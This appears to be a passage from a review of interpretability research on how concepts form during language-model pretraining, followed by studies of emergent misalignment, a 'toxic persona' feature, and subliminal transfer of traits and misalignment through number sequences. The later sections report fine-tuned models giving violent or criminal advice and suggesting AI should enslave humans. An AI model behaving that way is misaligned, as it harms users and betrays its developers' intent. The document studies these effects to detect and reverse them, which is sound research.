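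A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder with one dictionary for several models, or in this case for several checkpoints of one model. Researchers run the same text through every checkpoint. For each token, the crosscoder combines the activations $x^t$ from all checkpoints $t$ into a single strength for each dictionary entry:

$$f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_t e_i^t\cdot x^t+b_i\Big).$$

Each entry has a separate direction $d_i^t$ for every checkpoint, which the crosscoder uses to rebuild that checkpoint's activation:

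$$\hat{x}^t=c^t+\sum_i f_i\,d_i^t.$$

The loss is the autoencoder's loss summed over checkpoints:

$$L=\sum_t\Big(\lVert x^t-\hat{x}^t\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i^t\rVert\Big).$$

An entry therefore keeps its number throughout the run, and the length of its direction shows how strongly each checkpoint represents the category. Suppose an entry has a strength of 1 on plural nouns and 0 on everything else, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. At step 100, plural nouns have nothing in common, so their activations average (0, 0). At step 1,000 they share the pattern (0.5, 0), and at step 10,000 they share (0, 2). The loss is lowest when each direction is 0.05 shorter than the shared pattern, or zero if there is no pattern, so the lengths are 0, 0.45 and 1.95. The category is absent at step 100 and reaches 23% of its final strength by step 1,000. Its direction then turns 90 degrees by step 10,000, so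 matching separate dictionaries by direction would not have identified it as the same category.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the length of an entry's direction is a good measure. They trained probes to predict whether an entry was active from the activations at a single checkpoint. The probes tended to make smaller errors when the entry's direction at that checkpoint was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error. The probes' labels came from the crosscoder, so the result supports the dates but doesn't show that the entries are categories the model uses.

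A crosscoder is less suited to a category whose members change. The neuron that Cammarata traced from "iy" to "do it yourself" would probably appear as several entries, with one fading as the next grew.

### What happens around step 1,000

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of two Pythia models, one with 160 million weights and one with 6.9 billion. They used 32 checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000.

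Some features were already present at step 0, which fits Heap and colleagues' results for networks with random weights. These features weakened suddenly and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Most of the other features began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, and reached their peaks at very different times. Once formed, most were present in over 60% of the checkpoints. Since 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later, these features lasted for most of the remaining run. Their directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly at right angles, and they turned more slowly after that.

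More complex features tended to peak later. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme), and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with peak time, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The pattern was clearer for types of feature that Ge and colleagues could identify by fixed rules in the larger model. Features that respond to whatever follows a particular word appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence it has seen before, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. If a text has already mentioned "Ada Lovelace", an induction feature responds to the next "Ada" and helps predict "Lovelace". This requires information about which word came before "Lovelace" the first time, so it makes sense that features responding to the preceding word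 appeared first.

The loss falls fastest before most of these features exist. Ge and colleagues explain this by showing that the model first learns how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. Its loss during this period approaches the lowest value possible for a model that knows only these frequencies. They call this period the statistical learning phase and the next one the feature learning phase.

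They also measured how much room the features take up. The dimensionality of feature $i$ at a checkpoint is

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat{d}_i\cdot d_j)^2},$$

where $\hat{d}_i$ is the direction rescaled to length 1. It equals 1 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and is smaller if they overlap. In the pentagon example of superposition, each of the five features has a dimensionality of $1/(1+2\times0.31^2+2\times0.81^2)$, or 0.4. They add up to 2, which is exactly the number of dimensions available. In both Pythia models, the total fell early in training and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in the smaller model. Ge and colleagues suggest that the features from the random network were compressed to make room for new ones.

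"Statistical" and "feature" learning can overlap, because counts of word pairs are enough to arrange the months in a circle. The number of phases also depends on what is measured. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how activations spread over the available dimensions in Pythia and OLMo, another open model family, and found three phases.

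### How grammatical features change

The length of a direction doesn't show whether the model uses the feature. To test this, Ge and colleagues studied sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb has to agree with "teachers" and not with "desk". They scored how strongly the model preferred "are" to "is", then compared each sentence $x$ with a version $\tilde{x}$ that had a singular subject. A feature's estimated contribution to the score $m$ is

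$$\big[f_i(x)-f_i(\tilde{x})\big]\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}.$$

If a feature has a strength of 2 in the plural sentence and 0 in the singular one, and each unit of strength adds 0.4 to the score, its contribution is 0.8. The amount each unit adds can change between the two sentences, so the researchers averaged it over several points between them.

Features for plural nouns formed first. Features that respond to the end of a phrase such as "near the desk" formed later, and the feature that contributed most changed during training. The researchers then used ablation to check their estimates of these contributions. Switching off a few tens of the 98,304 features was enough to disrupt performance, and keeping only a few tens was enough to recover it. These results held across checkpoints on three tasks, though all three were simple.

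Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to study grammatical agreement in versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM with about a billion weights each. They compared two or three checkpoints at a time, chosen because the model's accuracy or activations had changed sharply between them. They estimated each feature's effect on agreement at each checkpoint, then divided it by the sum of that feature's effects at all the checkpoints compared. One Pythia feature for prepositions had shares of 0, 0.01 and 0.99 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, so nearly all of its effect was at the last checkpoint.

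Pythia's accuracy on agreement rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens (roughly steps 64 to 2,000). This timing fits the turning point in Ge and colleagues' models. Many of the important early features responded to particular tokens, such as "ans" in "vans". By 4 billion tokens, there was a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students" and "bloggers". Accuracy then levelled off, but the features kept changing. A developer who compares only scores can therefore miss that two equally accurate checkpoints rely on different categories.

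In BLOOM, some early features worked in only one language, including one for the main verb of an English sentence. By the end of training, the features that mattered most for agreement overlapped more across English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the shared ones responded to punctuation. Bayazit and colleagues warn that their conclusions depend on which checkpoints they chose, and that describing features by hand is partly subjective.

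### Applying the final dictionary to earlier checkpoints

A method that takes less compute is to train one autoencoder on the finished model and apply it to earlier checkpoints. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) did this in *The Birth of Knowledge* with 25 checkpoints of Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model. They gave the model exam questions on subjects such as physics, law and history, and counted how many of the autoencoder's labelled concepts became active.

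Under 3% were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share rose by 17.5 percentage points between steps 10,000 and 20,000, fell by 31.8 points by step 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points by step 40,000. It ended above 99%.

The fall in the middle may mean that the model reorganised its categories, as Sawmya and colleagues suggest. But a dictionary trained on the final model can detect a category in an earlier checkpoint only if that checkpoint already uses a similar direction. Ge and colleagues found that directions keep turning after step 1,000, so some categories may have been present all along in directions the dictionary couldn't detect. The autoencoder also allowed only one active entry per question, so a small change in strength could replace one concept with another. The results are better evidence of when the activations began to resemble those of the finished model than of when the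 categories formed.

The same problem affects Sawmya and colleagues' comparison of layers. Dictionaries from early layers responded strongly in those layers, hardly at all in the middle layers, and partly again in the last layer. They describe this as features disappearing and returning, but the middle layers may instead contain the same information in different directions.

### Word vectors and the output layer

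Comparing distances between word vectors avoids much of this difficulty, because rotating all the vectors together doesn't change the ordinary distances between them. In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) compared these distances with people's ratings of word similarity and with grammatical categories, using 339 checkpoints from Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B. The match with human ratings came close to its final level within 10,000 steps, and in Pythia the match with grammatical categories peaked after about 15% of training.

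The vectors of the 100 most common words settled first and lost all trace of their random starting values, while the vectors of rarer words kept some trace of theirs. In Pythia, some of the largest later changes were rare technical nouns moving closer to their plurals. Pythia's vectors matched human ratings of similarity, as between "car" and "truck", much better than ratings of looser relatedness, as between "car" and "road" (correlations of 0.56 and 0.21). For GloVe, which learns from words that occur near each other, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.50. This difference supports the earlier explanation of why Elman's network and word2vec grouped words differently.

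The output layer has its own word vectors, called unembedding vectors. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) showed that these vectors can lag behind the rest of the model. In Pythia 6.9B at training step 512, a probe on the final activations could classify the subject of a simple sentence as singular or plural almost perfectly, but the model still chose between verb forms at chance level.

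He and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the output vectors themselves instead of on activations. In all three Pythia models, the vectors reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600. In the smallest model, probes could detect all 35 of the broad WordNet categories tested, such as animals, by step 1,000.

They also trained four small models with 31 million weights, three of which differed only in how fast the output vectors learned. When the output vectors learned faster, the gap between what a probe could detect and what the model's predictions showed closed sooner. All four models had final losses within 0.06 nats of one another. Each setting had only one run. The effect may also be weaker in large models, where output vectors make up a much smaller share of the weights. Still, a date based on the model's answers may be when the output layer learned to use a category that already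 existed.

### What small models fail to keep

Sawmya and colleagues also compared ten sizes of Pythia at the end of training. Models with up to 160 million weights activated under 5% of the concepts, and the 410-million-weight model activated about 95%. For this comparison, the researchers rotated each smaller model's activations to match those of the largest. One measure of the match was poor for the smallest models and improved sharply at 410 million weights, the same size at which the concepts seemed to appear. The jump in activated concepts may therefore come partly from this matching step.

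Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, give a better-controlled account of the effect of size. They started with small networks that learn a mixture of tasks, each of which requires several features. The value of feature $j$ for task $k$ is

$$u_{k,j}=\pi_k\lambda_{k,j},$$

where $\pi_k$ is how often the task occurs and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is how much the feature contributes to it. They proved that the best network with room for $N$ features keeps the $N$ with the highest values. Short word vectors keep the patterns with the largest eigenvalues for the same reason.

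Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another makes up 5%, and the features of each contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. Weighted by each task's share of the data, the common task's features contribute 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, while the rare task's best feature contributes 0.05. A network with room for four features uses them all for the common task. If it has room for a fifth, it learns the rare task's best feature, because 0.05 is more than 0.038.

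More training doesn't help the smaller network, because updates from the common task overwrite what it learns about the rare one. The researchers showed this by withholding the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then presenting the missed examples together, which kept the total number of examples the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch and lost it before the next, while wide networks kept more and could build on it.

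To test this on language models, Huang and colleagues trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with two invented tasks, one of which was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order. The frequency of the task examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches, and only the larger models learned the rarer versions. In the neurons most important for the comparison task, updates from ordinary text interfered with the task in a model with 20 million weights but hardly at all in one with a billion.

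On this account, the size a model needs to acquire a category depends on how common and how complex that category is. A developer who needs a rare category could add more examples of it to the training data instead of building a larger model. Huang and colleagues used invented tasks to control frequency exactly, so it remains unclear how well their results describe natural categories.

### Do broad distinctions come first?

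The eigenmode theory of word vectors predicts that a model learns to tell animals from vehicles before it learns to tell cats from dogs. Bayazit and colleagues found that features for particular tokens came before features for whole classes of words. This may not contradict the theory, which is about distinctions that a model has to learn from the text. A network can tell tokens apart from the start because each has its own random vector, and a feature for one token may pass on this information. But the results show that the theory can't be extended to every feature in the middle layers.

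Other studies find that models learn simple or common features of language before complex or rare ones, which is a related but different claim. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that Pythia and OLMo 3 learn word forms before meanings. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) finds that general grammar scores plateau well before models begin to understand rarer constructions such as "let alone".

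In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 91 simple tasks and found that the models learned them in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. The models learned copying first, and they usually learned combined tasks, such as forming "running" and then capitalising it, after the simpler tasks that make them up. The order was consistent when the researchers counted a task as learned once a model reached a fixed accuracy, such as 80%, but not when they used a fraction of each model's own best score.

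Papadimitriou and Prince's results fit the theory best because they concern word vectors, which the theory describes. The general structure of the vectors forms early, and later changes include fine adjustments to rare words. But common words also get more updates, and the researchers could not separate the effect of frequency from the other influences they tested. The 35 WordNet categories in the study by He and colleagues are all broad, so they can't show whether narrower categories form later. A direct test would follow the same words through several levels of WordNet, for example from animal to bird to owl, and compare distinctions that involve equally common words.

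### Sudden or gradual?

Ge and colleagues found that some features form abruptly and others gradually in the same model. Even for a single category, the estimated time of formation depends on what researchers measure. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used three measures to date subject–verb agreement in Pythia 410M. Two of these were a probe's accuracy, corrected for memorisation, which improved fastest around step 300, and the model's own choices between sentences, which improved fastest around step 1,400.

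The third measure is how strongly the training loss depends on the directions a probe uses, and it first peaked around step 360. A probe for parts of speech might use 15 of the 2,048 dimensions in Pythia 1B. Fifteen random directions would account for 0.73% of the loss's sensitivity to the activations. If the probe's directions account for 2.9%, four times as much, the score is $\log_2 4=2$. The researchers then subtract the score of a control probe trained on random labels.

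For 9 of 12 other concepts in Pythia 1B, this measure first peaked before the probe improved fastest. When Wang and colleagues instead used the point where half of the measure's total had accumulated, that point came before the probe's fastest improvement for only 4 of the 12. Nearly half of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, so a single point in training may not describe how a concept forms.

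The spacing of checkpoints also affects how sudden a change looks. Suppose a feature grows steadily from step 1,000 to step 10,000. Checkpoints every 1,000 steps would show it gaining 11% of its final strength each time, while the first and last checkpoints alone would show it appearing all at once. Sawmya and colleagues' late checkpoints are 10,000 steps apart, so the largest jump they measured could have taken anywhere from a few steps to 10,000.

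Leaving out early checkpoints can also remove nearly all of one class of features. In He and colleagues' main dictionary for Pythia 1B, 24% of the output-layer features peaked early and then decayed. When they left out all checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%. Pythia's published checkpoints also can't show exactly how abrupt the change around step 1,000 is, because none fall between steps 512 and 1,000.

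## How narrow fine-tuning brings out a toxic persona learned in pretraining

Fine-tuning can strengthen a category formed in pretraining even when that category has no obvious connection to the new task. In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes gave violent advice or suggested that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model is one that behaves in ways its developers did not intend, and in these studies the word refers mainly to malicious or dangerous answers.

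### Insecure code for users and for a class

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each, a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies vulnerable code without mentioning the flaw. According to Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026), a press release on the study, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The effect also appeared in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

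The 20% rate comes from eight questions that the researchers selected because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, reports that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly surprising.

Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the effect. In a more informative control, described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), Betley and colleagues kept the vulnerable code but changed the requests so that users asked for it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, although the code was nearly identical in both datasets. The assistant was now giving a teacher the flawed code they had asked for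 instead of slipping flaws into people's programs.

### Finding the toxic persona

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the change inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the fine-tuning data did not have to be code. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance or one of several other subjects also caused broad misalignment, while correct advice on the same subjects did not. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained on bad car advice recommended robbing a bank.

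They then trained a sparse autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data, using activations from the middle layer. Its dictionary had 2.1 million features. For each feature $i$, they compared its average strength on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning:

$$\Delta_i=\bar f_i^{\,\text{after}}-\bar f_i^{\,\text{before}}.$$

A feature's activation can increase without affecting the model's answers, so the researchers took the 1,000 features with the largest increases and steered the model with each one. Ten of them strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, ranked tenth by increase in activation.

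In a public collection of web text, the passages that activate this feature most are usually quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it activates on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions, especially those that give the model a character to play. Adding the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comic villain. Subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. In both cases, the researchers limited the steering so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.

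Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features caused factual errors. A single "evil" direction therefore doesn't account for everything the fine-tuned models did.

The toxic persona feature became more active in every misaligned model, and its activity perfectly separated these models from the aligned ones in the study. It also gave an early warning of misalignment in models trained on a mix of correct and incorrect examples. The feature became more active with only 5% incorrect data, when the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code.

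### Why a broad change can be easier than a narrow one

The mechanism that Wang and colleagues propose has three steps:

1. During pretraining, the model learns to represent many kinds of character, including malicious ones, because this helps it predict what they say.
2. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful assistant to supply flawed code without a warning. Strengthening that character therefore makes the fine-tuning examples more probable and lowers the loss.
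3. Pretraining has linked the same character to lies, threats and crime, so these become more likely too.

The second step competes with a narrower solution, which is to learn "write insecure code" and leave everything else alone. A made-up model with two adjustable numbers shows why gradient descent might not choose it. Let $a$ be the strength of a malicious character in every context and $b$ the strength of a rule that applies only to code. Both start at zero. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and in this model they are

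$$\text{insecure code: } -4+4a+b,\qquad \text{harmful answer elsewhere: } -6+4a.$$

The character has four times the effect of the new rule on the log-odds of insecure code, because the model has already learned what such a character does. Each step of gradient descent changes each number in proportion to its effect, so $a$ grows four times as fast as $b$.

| | $a$ | $b$ | Insecure code | Harmful answers elsewhere |
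|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 2% | 0.2% |
| After gradient descent | 1.27 | 0.32 | 80% | 28% |
| Narrow rule alone | 0 | 5.39 | 80% | 0.2% |

The narrow solution fits the examples equally well, but it requires a total change in the weights, $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, of 5.39 instead of 1.31. If the narrow rule could grow only to 1.31, the model would write insecure code 6% of the time. The result depends on the assumption that the existing character has the larger effect. If the two effects were reversed, fine-tuning would mostly learn the narrow rule.

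This account also explains the security course result. A helpful assistant would write insecure code for a teacher who asked for it, so the model was already fairly likely to produce those examples, and training on them would do little to strengthen a malicious character.

According to *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that in real models, a generally misaligned solution consistently reached a lower loss on narrowly misaligned data than a narrow one did. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer training towards better-behaved solutions by changing the learning schedule, but found no strong examples that kept the training loss as low. They could also use the activations a question produced before fine-tuning to partly predict how misaligned the fine-tuned model's answer would be.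 Some of the outcome therefore depends on what the model already represents.

Nadaf tested the mechanism by intervening during training. Before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on anything harmful, he had it read the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was the same, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The directions he found this way in four unrelated subjects overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random directions would overlap by 0.0008.

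When he removed these directions throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the untouched model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. This could be because the model learns the narrow task through the character, or because the intervention made the task hard to learn.

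Spreading the same number of bad examples over four subjects caused more misalignment than concentrating them in one. This fits the idea that training strengthens a character, because someone who gives bad advice on four subjects is more likely to be malicious than someone who gives it on one.

### Replications and rival explanations

The effect is less universal than it first appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights), became more misaligned in both runs. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models (a correlation of 0.67). All 12 models became more misaligned when fine-tuned on reckless medical advice, but this generalisation is less surprising because many of the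 test questions concern safety and harm.

The result of the security-course control did not replicate in Nadaf's model either. The model gave misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2% of cases after training on insecure code and in 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the security-class version. A more sensitive measure, based on the first training step, did show the expected difference, but it was small. The contrast between the two datasets may therefore be hard to detect in models of this size, where emergent misalignment is weak to begin with.

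In the insecure-code runs that produced misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models had learned on average 93% of the coding task before misalignment became detectable. Stopping training early could often prevent it. They conclude that the misalignment comes from training past the point where the task is learned. This seems to conflict with the idea that models learn the task through a malicious character.

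The two-number model suggests that there may be no conflict, because harmful answers can lag behind insecure code even if both have the same cause. When the model writes insecure code half the time, it gives harmful answers elsewhere only 10% of the time. Further training that raises the rate of insecure code from 80% to 95% raises the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 63%, because the toxic persona is still getting stronger when the coding score has little room left to rise.

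Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it. They suggest that fine-tuning on insecure code may erode the effects of earlier alignment training instead of adding something new. Erosion alone doesn't easily explain a result from Wang and colleagues, who repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Fine-tuning on bad advice made this version about as misaligned as it made the ordinary one.

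Narrow fine-tuning may both strengthen a toxic persona and weaken the assistant persona. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation in four open models and weakened features for refusals and the assistant's identity. In Llama 3.1 8B, strengthening a feature for claims about being an assistant cut the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on bad medical advice from 22.9% to 1.7%.

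A third explanation is that the model becomes worse at keeping characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes an experiment to distinguish this from a shift towards a harmful character. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while training it to answer questionnaires as different people in the same way the base model does. If the assistant still became malicious, damage to the other characters could not be the cause.

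Some apparent misalignment may also result from a loss of general capability. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models and found that their susceptibility to misalignment varied widely. The most susceptible, Ministral-3-14B, also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general capability, so part of its misalignment score may reflect poorer answers rather than malicious ones.

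### How easily can developers reverse it?

Wang and colleagues found that a little more fine-tuning was enough to suppress the misalignment. They fine-tuned the GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code again, this time on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. If fine-tuning had built the bad behaviour separately for every subject, such a small correction in one subject would be unlikely to remove it from the others.

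In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw an even faster reversal in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using safe financial advice. About 40 examples greatly reduced misalignment, and the model then resisted a second round of harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again. A fast recovery is therefore weak evidence unless the two datasets are alike in superficial features such as length, though this doesn't refute the GPT-4o result, which came from a different model and different data.

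Corrective training may also leave some effects of the original training in place. After the same amount of corrective training, the GPT-4o model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Nadaf tried to remove the disposition by editing the weights of finished models, but it persisted after all three kinds of edit he tested.

### Evidence that the persona comes from pretraining

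The dictionary feature existed before the harmful fine-tuning, since Wang and colleagues could use it to make the original GPT-4o misaligned. But that model had already gone through both pretraining and chat training, so the test doesn't show which stage produced the feature. Two of the results above make chat training a less likely source. The version without safety training also became misaligned, and each of the two base models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested became more misaligned in one of two runs.

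Wang and colleagues also found broad misalignment when they used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". The examples in ordinary fine-tuning come from another model told to give wrong answers, so they might contain traces of a malicious character. But in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. A score contains far too little information to describe such a character, so the model probably already had one.

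Vetter and colleagues looked for the kind of text that could have taught models the toxic persona. They selected features that caused misalignment in their four models and searched a million web documents for the ones that activated each feature most. The strongest feature, in Google's Gemma 3 27B, caused misalignment in 62% of answers when added to a harmless model, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. This feature responded to villains in fiction. Others responded to accounts of domination and abuse, or to mockery on any subject. Many of the documents that activated the features most were opinion blogs and fan pages about fictional characters.

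These matches are correlational. The developers have not published the training data, so the researchers searched a similar collection, and the model may not have learned a feature from the documents that activate it. When the researchers rewrote the documents as chat responses, preserving their content, and fine-tuned models on them, at most 4.6% of the models' answers were misaligned and many were incoherent.

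They then had a language model write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on these raised misalignment in Gemma 3 to 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers inspired by random documents. The villainous content therefore matters, but so does something about the form or the machine-written style. One interpretation they offer is that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the role of assistant. A story about a villain would then have little effect because it doesn't present the villain as the assistant.

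A direct test would leave such documents out of pretraining and check whether the feature still forms. Vetter and colleagues did not have the resources to run it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closest, because its experiments changed the pretraining data. Adding documents on misaligned AI systems, which made up about 1% of the text, raised misaligned answers on one set of questions from 45% to 51%. Adding documents on well-behaved AI systems lowered them to 9%. Pretraining text can therefore change how a model later behaves, but these documents were about AI, and the result doesn't establish where the toxic persona feature came from.

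### What chat training adds

Ordinary chat training might create categories that the base model lacked. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, looked for them with crosscoders trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The usual kind of crosscoder found 3,176 entries whose direction had length zero in the base model but not in the chat model. Most of these entries were not specific to the chat model, so a length of zero in the base model doesn't by itself show that chat training created the category.

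A crosscoder can make a category appear to be absent from the base model when it is present, for two reasons. The crosscoder's penalty, which took 0.05 off the length of every direction in the plural-noun example, can shorten a weak direction to zero. The crosscoder may also use one entry for the category in the chat model and a combination of other entries for it in the base model.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues took each entry's direction in the chat model and calculated what multiple of it, $\beta$, best fitted each model's activations. They then computed

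$$\nu=\frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}.$$

A value near 0 means the category is specific to the chat model, and a value near 1 means both models represent it equally. A crosscoder that limits the number of active entries, instead of penalising their length, produced far fewer of these errors. Its categories included several kinds of refusal, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own experiences.

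These entries also affect the output. The researchers took the base model's activations, added the half of the entries most specific to the chat model, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Over the first few tokens of a response, this closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions. The same number of less specific entries closed only 6%.

Even so, the base model may already have had these categories in some form before chat training. For example, it could have a category for characters who refuse a request, and chat training could make that category respond when a user asks how to build a bomb. Minder and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a new category from an old one that responds in new situations.

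### A preference for owls, passed on through numbers

Fine-tuning can bring out a trait even when the examples have no visible connection to it. In work on what they call subliminal learning, first released in 2025, Cloud and colleagues told one copy of GPT-4.1, the teacher, to prefer a particular animal or tree and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on the numbers alone. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named its teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Misalignment also passed from teacher to student, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

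It occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model. The theory behind this starts with two copies of a network and makes a small change $\Delta$ to the teacher's weights. On a given input, the teacher's output changes by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ contains the effect of each weight on each output. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's output, its weights change by $\eta J^{T}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

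$$\Delta\cdot(\eta J^{T}J\Delta)=\eta\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Suppose a model's number output is $w_1+w_2$ and its preference for owls is $w_1$. Raising the teacher's $w_1$ by 1 raises both outputs by 1. Training a student only to match the numbers raises each of its two weights by 0.5, so its preference for owls rises half as much as the teacher's. In a different model, the number output might depend on $w_2$ and $w_3$ instead, and learning the numbers would not change the preference for owls.

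In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like a direction added to its activations, and that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar direction. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the directions for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs could not steer the model towards those animals, and students did not pick up a preference for them either. As with the toxic persona, the examples seem to strengthen something the model can already represent.

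The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on how many weights LoRA added to the model, and that it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead. A student model that had learned to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50% of answers when it was given the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13% when it wasn't. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later produced the effect in a small Pythia model while training all its weights, so the first paper's title overstates the finding.

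Tang and colleagues also corrected the claim that teacher and student must have the same starting point. They trained students on numbers from many different teachers and counted the runs in which a student's preference was stronger than every control student's. The last column gives the typical rise in the probability of naming the animal in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
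|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these shares are well above chance, so a shared starting point strengthens the effect but isn't necessary for it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap between larger models. Qwen and Llama students were each trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student did so in a few percent.

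Some of what passes between different models may be as simple as how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. In Pythia, when teacher and student were the same model, this preserved 40 to 92% of the effect, but in OLMo it preserved only 5 to 36%. Starting weights also mattered less in OLMo, where students that shared only the pretraining text with their teacher gained slightly more than those that shared only the starting weights (3.4 points against 2.1).

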